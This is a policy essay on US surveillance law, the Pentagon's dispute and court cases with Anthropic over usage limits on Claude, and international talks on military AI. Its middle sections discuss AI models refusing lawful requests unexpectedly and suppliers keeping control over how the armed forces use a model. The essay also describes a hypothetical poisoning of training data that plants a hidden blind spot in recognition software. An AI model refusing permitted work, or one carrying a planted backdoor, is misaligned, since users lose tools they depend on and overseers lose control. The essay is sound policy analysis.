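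An analyst could have done all this by hand, but not for everybody. If one profile took a day, a team of 100 analysts would need about 40 years to profile a million people. Labour costs once limited such surveillance even where the law did not, and AI removes most of those costs. Anthropic was objecting to this kind of use when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance.

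The first step is the most likely to change. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand the information". A government lawyer can answer that a buyer demands nothing, since the broker is free to refuse. The teacher can reply that she has the same interest in her movements whether or not the agency pays for the records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Kagan also rejected the idea that people give up their privacy, and allow companies to pass their data to the government, by "doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". This reasoning favours the teacher, but the court has not ruled on purchases.

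Whether an agency needs a warrant to combine data it lawfully holds is a separate question. In the closest dispute, over Section 702, a federal judge in New York held in December 2024 that querying lawfully collected messages for information about an American can be a separate search. The FISA court has rejected that view, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. A lawyer could use the New York ruling to argue that asking AI to assemble a profile is also a new search, but if the FISA court is right, the constitutional check mostly ends once the agency has the data.

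ODNI's analytic standards do little to help the teacher. Under them, analysts should include personal details in a report only where those details serve a specific analytic purpose, but this rule doesn't limit what the software works out before the report is written.

### Whether "lawful" has become too wide

The government says the law already forbids abuse. NSPM-11 bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, and a court reviews the Section 702 programme every year. WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports that officials consider a warrant for each search legally unnecessary and too cumbersome, and say they have reduced improper searches. CyberScoop reports that Congress made 56 changes to the programme in 2024, though supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the figures since then.

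The programme is useful. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress that requiring a second approval to look at information already collected would be a mistake in cases of terrorism or espionage. A practical argument supports his view. If foreign hackers are targeting an American engineer, the FBI may want to search for her name to warn her, but it has no probable cause against her because she is the victim. A warrant rule would need an exception for such cases.

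These arguments support access to foreigners' messages much better than they support buying Americans' location records. A large share of the president's briefing may depend on Section 702 even if little of it depends on searches for Americans. None of the figures concern data brokers.

Critics reply that agencies have broken the existing rules and that the rules permit too much. FBI analysts improperly searched Section 702 data for political figures and for people connected with the 2020 racial justice protests and the Capitol riot of January 2021. In April 2026 a senator told the Senate that on 17 March the FISA court had found major compliance problems, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The court's opinion was still classified at the time, and the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee pressed for its release to inform the debate on renewal, in a letter reproduced by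 Congress.wiki (2026).

The clearest evidence about purchases comes from the same speech, which noted that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had confirmed that the bureau was buying Americans' location data. The senator said that immigration agencies and the Pentagon could do so too. Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access* describes a $22.8 million contract for a Thomson Reuters database and purchases of real-time phone tracking by immigration and border agencies. Patel confirmed the FBI's purchases before *Chatrie*, and it is unclear whether the bureau has changed its practice since.

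Oversight has also weakened. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog, leaving it without a quorum. The FISA court did find problems with the Section 702 programme, so the opinion piece *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) somewhat overstates the case when it argues that nobody can independently verify the programme's compliance record. But the court depends heavily on what the government reports to it and does not supervise purchases from brokers.

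The critics have the better argument about scope. A ban on unlawful surveillance does not prevent the teacher's profile if most of the steps in compiling it are lawful. Nobody outside the government knows how often agencies compile such profiles, but agencies could publish how many Americans they looked up in purchased data, and how many of those were suspects, without revealing a source. If they looked up few people and most were suspects, the case for new restrictions would be weaker.

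### The bills before Congress

Some of the bills from 2026 would control access to data, and others would control what the armed forces do with AI.

| Proposal | Who must comply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act, led in the Senate by Ron Wyden | Federal agencies | Warrant to read Americans' Section 702 messages, except in emergencies; warrant to buy their data |
| SAFE Act, led by Dick Durbin and Mike Lee | Federal agencies | Also addresses searches and data brokers |
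| Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills | The Pentagon | No AI for domestic mass surveillance (Slotkin) or domestic surveillance (Gillibrand) |
| Schiff's bill | The Pentagon | No AI profiling of people solely for protected activities |
| Senate committee's defence bill | The Pentagon | No AI tracking of constitutionally protected groups or individuals |
| Senate Republican leaders' position | Agencies using Section 702 | Renewal without new restrictions |

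The Pentagon includes the NSA, but not the FBI, the CIA or the immigration agencies. A ban on military AI surveillance would therefore not cover several of the agencies known to buy Americans' data. The word "solely" also creates the same loophole in Schiff's bill as in the 2024 framework. Liang considers the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

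Wyden's bill would cover more of the teacher's profile. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a sponsor in the House, says the bill would also restrict searches of data collected outside FISA and forbid agencies to target a foreigner as a pretext for spying on an American. The agency would need a warrant for the teacher's location records and her messages to the cousin, but it could still combine her public posts with travel records. A purpose limit like Slotkin's would therefore add protection even if Wyden's bill passed.

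The SAFE Act could be easier to pass. Its 2024 version would have let an analyst run a search without a court order, requiring one only to read the messages found. The FBI could then quickly learn whether the hacked engineer appeared in the data without reading her conversations.

Reform has had close to majority support in the House for some time. A warrant requirement failed there on a 212–212 tie in 2024, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*. The House did pass a separate bill against buying data that year. A coalition letter from Demand Progress (2026) opposes renewing Section 702 until Congress closes the data broker gap, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI makes both the warrant requirement and limits on buying data more urgent. The House's compromise in April required lawyers to approve targeted reviews of Americans' information and set prison terms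 of up to five years for deliberate misuse, but it did not require a warrant. It died in the Senate over an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

The next attempt to renew Section 702 could come within weeks. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January, Sledge reports. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do this through the defence act. One vote could then restrict AI surveillance by the armed forces while renewing the FBI's warrantless access to Section 702 data. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Collection can continue until March, so Congress could wait for the new members without an immediate loss of intelligence.

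### How Britain authorises bulk data

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's intelligence services need a warrant to keep or examine a "bulk personal dataset", one in which most of the people are of no intelligence interest. This applies even if the agency bought the data. A minister must find the warrant necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge must approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects how the agencies use the data, and anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without first proving it.

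MI5 would therefore need a judge's approval before using location records it bought on everyone in the teacher's city, whereas an American intelligence agency can approve a similar purchase itself. But a British warrant can cover a whole class of datasets, and analysts do not need a new one for each person they look up. Wyden's bill would protect the teacher more directly by requiring a judge to consider her case.

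The British rules have other gaps. They apply to the intelligence services but not to police or immigration officers. A 2024 amendment also created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, which could include public social media posts. AI weakens the reason for this lighter procedure because it can extract a great deal of information by combining posts that each reveal little.

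The tribunal is willing to rule against the agencies, but breaches can last for years before it does. In 2016 it found that their use of bulk personal datasets had breached privacy rights until the government disclosed the practice in 2015. In 2023 it found that MI5 had unlawfully held personal data between 2014 and 2019.

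## Who sets the limits when the military buys AI from companies

The Pentagon buys its most capable AI models from companies, and it wants the law to be the only limit on how it uses them. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to sell on those terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label officials usually reserve for hostile or compromised suppliers. One federal court has since ruled that he broke the law, and another, applying a different statute, has ruled that he did not.

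### Two dangers in the supply chain

An enemy can tamper with a military AI system before the armed forces receive it. Suppose a spy adds doctored photographs to a company's training data so that its recognition software ignores any launcher with a white stripe on its roof. The software would pass ordinary tests, which include no such launchers, but fail once the enemy paints the stripes. A foreign-made chip could hide a similar fault. An enemy can also steal a model or copy it by distillation. The armed forces then lose their lead, but their own copy still works.

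A supplier can openly disrupt military use of its AI by forbidding some uses, training its next model to refuse them, or ending sales. Users notice a refusal at once, but may not notice a planted fault until it kills someone. Even so, a refusal during an operation can leave a unit without a tool it was counting on.

With NSPM-11, the White House barred any "commercial entity or adversary" from disabling or altering AI systems without the government's approval.

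The memorandum's other measures against tampering and theft rely on cooperation. Agencies are to share threat intelligence with "willing" companies, stage mock attacks on models, protect data centres and help to vet staff. The published text does not exclude foreign-made models or components by name.

Agencies must buy the newest models from several companies to guard against unreliable suppliers. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head who grants an exception, such as for testing or an urgent operation, must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Buying from more companies makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one, but it also gives spies more companies to break into.

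It is unclear whether a company could lose its contracts over a usage policy alone. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in an analysis carried by Mondaq, thinks the termination order is aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the memorandum never mentions usage policies. A company that forbids a use only on paper, with no technical means of stopping it, lacks the "capability to prevent use" that the memorandum targets, although a company that trains its model to refuse arguably has it.

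The memorandum also cannot make a company supply its next model. A copy of the current model on a classified server would keep working after the company left, but at the current pace of progress it would soon be out of date.

### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, most of which is undisputed. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. The company's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those prohibitions were already in place when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract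 in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for office staff. The Pentagon demanded an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the military use a purchased model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the seller's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then required the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

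A military operation then deepened the mistrust. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify it as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited the question as evidence that the company might interfere, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits.

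On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised his order to contractors.

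Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### What the two courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
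| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |
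| Effect | Designation and wider bans set aside | Claude excluded from Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary planning sabotage. The government did not dispute that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down, or see what users type. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

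Lin found the government's written rationale just as weak. It consisted entirely of a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael produced the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government did not explain in the record why a milder step, such as ending the contract, would not have been enough. Lin also ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a chance to respond before it acted.

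The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Whether training a model to refuse is manipulation

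The September ruling depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority asked what a supplier does to a product's function and considered the supplier's motive irrelevant.

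By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the company's control over training and future updates. According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also cited past refusals. In California, the government had stressed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix those refusals.

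Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. By the same logic, a rule against punching, kicking or otherwise touching a referee does not forbid shaking hands. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

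The comparison between the two statutes favours Katsas, because Congress already had a law about adversaries who subvert systems and in 2018 chose the broader words "any person" and "manipulate". But his reading is far too broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so every leading model would meet the definition, and the defence secretary could choose which company to exclude. According to the National Law Review's analysis, the definition could also cover a software seller that can cut off customers who do not pay, or one that sends out updates. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described, in its own words, the threats it had in mind.

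The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, but it is still reasonable to worry about surprise refusals. Suppose a new version refuses one lawful request in 1,000. A test with 500 requests would have a 61 per cent chance of finding no refusals, and a headquarters that made 10,000 requests a day would then get about ten refusals daily. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Every company's models have this problem, so it is a good reason to keep a second model ready but a weaker reason to exclude a single supplier.

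### Whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking out

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. Lin relied on statements by government officials. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement.

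Both findings can be right, because the courts were judging different measures. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why agencies with no role in war had to stop using it or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all ties. Anger at the company's public stance is a more plausible reason for those two measures.

The surviving designation may still have some of the effect of the order that the government could not defend. It bars contractors from using Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of a Pentagon contract. It is unclear whether that covers products such as accounting software with Claude built in, and the National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the label had done much damage, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. That valuation is little guide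 to how the same label would affect a small supplier that depends on military work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. The company argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

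The court does not appear to have decided by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic won, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but it could not use this designation to keep contractors from using Claude.

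### Elected control and the maker's knowledge

The government's best argument is that it answers to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop paying for a war, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses.

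This control would be a problem even if the company's limits were wise, because somebody has to interpret them. It may be unclear whether "mass surveillance" includes tracking 5,000 suspected smugglers, or whether "fully autonomous" describes a drone that hunts for tanks in an area a commander chose. An officer cannot wait for a company's lawyers to decide. If one system combined models from several suppliers, the strictest supplier's terms could govern the whole operation.

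Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows where its product is unreliable. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer can set such limits without taking over military command, just as an aircraft manufacturer can set a maximum speed without commanding the air force. The developer has seen how a model behaves in training and with many other customers, while the Pentagon receives a finished product.

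That argument supports the limit on weapons much better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic did raise a reliability concern about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was that the law is out of date. Although the weaknesses in US surveillance law make that objection strong, a software company has no special authority to settle it.

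Even for weapons, the maker's knowledge is incomplete. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and military testers may understand combat conditions better than the company does. A company's technical expertise is a good reason to require it to disclose what it knows about failures and to let it decline a sale, but not to let it decide, after a sale, which military operations are acceptable.

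The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to do business with it. They disagree about whether the government may act against a company that refuses, beyond switching suppliers.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic three days earlier that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power". His January order covers all AI contracts, so unless he exempted them, OpenAI and Google have both accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. Some of their employees disagreed and filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

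OpenAI's arrangement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff, but he was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI. Whether he was right depends on what the layer can do. If it can block a lawful request and the Pentagon cannot switch it off, it limits the military much as Anthropic wanted to. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would then apply to OpenAI too, and a future secretary in a dispute with the company could designate it.

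If the layer can only observe, it restrains nobody unless someone acts on what it records. The military version of Claude already had such a monitor, which gave each request a risk score but could not intervene. Anthropic could not see the scores.

### Anthropic models the government kept using

The government did not act as though all of Anthropic's products were dangerous. In April the company offered its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The Pentagon's National Security Agency began deploying it that month, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. In late August the government was still discussing further work with the company.

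In June the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it was concerned that their security restrictions could fail. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that it lifted the controls a few weeks later, after the two sides agreed on guardrails. In March the administration had faulted the company for restricting its model too much. The two positions are consistent if the government wants firm restrictions on everyone's use of the models except its own.

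Lin convincingly treated the continued cooperation as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, but it is weaker evidence against the D.C. Circuit's narrower reasoning. An analyst can switch to another security tool if one refuses to examine some code, whereas a refusal during an air defence operation could get people killed. NSPM-11 also allows agencies to make temporary exceptions for excluded suppliers, so using one Anthropic model while banning another does not contradict the policy.

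### Whether contracts can replace public rules

The Anthropic dispute largely supports Tillipman's objection to "regulation by contract".

If the Pentagon spied on an American in breach of Anthropic's terms, that person could not enforce the terms and would probably never learn of the breach. Anthropic probably would not learn of it either, because it cannot see what users ask. If it did find out, its main remedy would be to stop selling, and the government has shown how it may respond. The limits also last only until another company offers a similar model without them, which in this case took hours. NSPM-11 also allows agencies to use open-source models and software they build themselves, which may have no outside supplier to object.

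Contracts have advantages over statutes. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses that Congress had been slow to address. A contract can also list the tasks for which a model has passed tests, require the company to give notice before updating it, and set an acceptable error rate. A statute with that much detail would be out of date within months.

A supplier that accepts the any-lawful-use clause permits every use that Congress has not forbidden, which makes public rules more important. If Congress enacted Senator Slotkin's ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance, the clause would no longer permit that surveillance in any company's contract, and suppliers would not have to negotiate for the exclusion. Her ban on autonomous weapons would change less, because the defence secretary could waive it.

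Public rules would still depend on information that only the companies have. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which could provide some of that information. Congress could then decide which uses to forbid, and contracts could cover what each model is good enough to do.

There is little evidence that a supplier's limits have ever constrained the Pentagon. Lin's order describes no case in which either of Anthropic's two limits stopped a military operation. In the closest case, the executive asked about an operation abroad, and the company took no action afterward.

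## Whether restraint can hold between rival states

American laws and contracts do not bind China or Russia, and governments are reluctant to give up a useful weapon if their rivals keep it. No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The United States, China and Russia have accepted some common wording on human judgment, but each decides for itself what it requires. Restraint is most likely to last where a country that abandons it would gain little, or where its rivals would find out in time to respond.

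### What is known about China and Russia

China publishes its military doctrine in outline. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps forces to sense, decide and attack. That is a statement of intent, and procurement records are closer to practice. Researchers at Georgetown University studied 343 AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that autonomous vehicles were the largest category. Those contracts are now old, the public records leave out secret work, and an order for software does not prove that it works.

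Most claims about who is ahead come from politicians. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States led China in AI by "at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in a story published by Dawn that Russia and China were "moving very fast". Both could be right, since a country can be behind and catching up, but neither man gave evidence about particular weapons.

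The best evidence on Russia comes from the war in Ukraine, and much of it is supplied by Ukraine, which has a reason to stress the threat. For example, the claim that Russia's V2U drone can choose and hit targets by itself comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Ukraine can examine the wreckage, which can show that a drone had the processor and software to pick a target, but not how often Russian crews let it do so.

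Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and argued that such weapons could reduce harm in war, according to a machine transcript of a September 2026 meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its "forms and methods". Under that rule, activating a drone an hour before it finds a target could count as human control.

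China has sounded more open to a ban, but only a narrow one. In 2018 it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that nobody can stop once active, that kill indiscriminately and that evolve by themselves. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They agree they should review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life, and be able to switch off any that do not work as intended. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. China and Russia have not endorsed it, and NSPM-11 no longer directs American agencies to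 follow it.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares the summits' three outcome documents, none of which is binding.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
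| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of them. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first. Others joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine. The signatories affirmed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that they also encouraged each other to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Because of that condition, a government could share nothing and still claim to be following the principle.

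China rejected the Seoul text mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. Two months later, China affirmed human control over nuclear use in a joint statement with President Biden, so it probably objected more to the wording or the forum than to the principle. The A Coruña text left the subject out, although an expert commission set up through the summits had recommended a binding agreement on it. The text also omitted the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS attributes this second omission to the resources the proposals would need.

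### The United Nations talks

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days drafting the elements of a possible agreement. Its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a late draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon would count as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of the target, so the definition would cover a drone searching a valley for any tank of a certain model, as the Pentagon's directive does.

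The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, with Russia, China and the United States joining the consensus. The report describes these weapons, requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of war, and sets out measures on risk and accountability. The American delegate praised the passages on human judgment as "critical advances". But the report is not a treaty, and the experts left open whether its elements would ever become one.

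Russia, the United States and others also insisted on weakening the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version does not mention design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also covers only the law of war, while earlier drafts covered all international law. The United States has already accepted reliability, explainability and traceability as NATO principles, but it may have been less willing to accept them in a text that could become law.

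By then 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, wanted to negotiate binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations at a review conference in November. After a week of talks that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. For now, the mandate commits governments to more talks but does not limit their weapons. The experts will work by consensus and recommend what legal status the result should have. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

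Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. American diplomats looked for a compromise but hesitated over a binding treaty. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding text, while China and Iran were open to a new protocol. So several American allies were more cautious about binding law than China, at least in public. But supporting a protocol is easier when Russia is likely to block it, and only negotiating specific limits would show what China would accept.

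Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They have enough support to do so, since 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations in October. But the United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. Members could also leave a treaty on autonomous weapons if they came to believe that an armed neighbour outside it was about to attack.

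### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

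They seem to have gone further when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. It says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and does not mention military operations.

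TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Even Bessent's version does not restrict most autonomous weapons. If a general ordered an offensive by 1,000 drones, that order would count as human involvement in the launch, and the drones could then choose every target.

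The incident channel may be more useful because it does not require either side to give anything up. If a faulty update sent an American drone into Chinese airspace, an officer could call to explain before China retaliated. China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since an attacker could give the same one to delay a response. Regular exchanges about smaller incidents would help, since each side could learn what the other's genuine accidents look like.

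### Two games about rushing

Brekelmans calls the governments' problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by abandoning restraint, but both end up worse off if both do so. Whether he is right depends on what a country gains by rushing alone.

Suppose two rivals each choose between restraint and rushing a new AI weapon into service. Each pair of numbers gives how good an outcome is for the first country, then for the second.

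| | Rival restrains | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Rush** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this first game, a country that expects its rival to show restraint should do the same, because 4 is better than 3. One that expects its rival to rush should rush too, because 2 is better than 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is true when *p* is greater than two thirds. Two governments that both prefer restraint could still rush if each thought there was only an even chance that the other would hold back.

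If a lone rusher gets 5 instead of 3, rushing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't help because even a country certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by rushing.

### Which game fits which use

A state with a secure second-strike capability would gain little from handing nuclear launch to AI, so its choice resembles the first game or an even easier one. A state whose weapons might not survive a first strike could see automation as a large gain and might face the second game, so two rivals can face different games over the same technology.

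Drones that attack without a radio link put rival states closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because the drones' resistance to jamming could decide a battle. Software for finding mobile missiles and submarines does the same, since a country that alone has it might be able to threaten its rival's deterrent.

It is less clear whether a state would gain by rushing to use AI for selecting targets while its rivals held back. It would benefit from a much faster flow of accurate targets, but untested software could waste munitions, kill civilians or hit the state's own troops. Hegseth, in arguing for speed, assumes that the benefit would outweigh these harms. Data on how many AI-proposed targets were wrong, and on how much the strikes changed the course of a campaign, would help test that assumption.

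Some precautions benefit a country whatever its rival does. A country that tests its drones properly, for example, may field them a little later but loses fewer of its own soldiers to mistakes. Governments do not need an agreement to take such precautions, though they may need to resist pressure to meet their own deadlines.

### What verification would change

Inspection can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is possible. In the version where a lone rusher gets 5, the other side might discover the rush early enough to catch up, leaving both with 2. If the chance of this is above one third, a lone rusher can expect less than the 4 it would get by holding back alongside a restrained rival.

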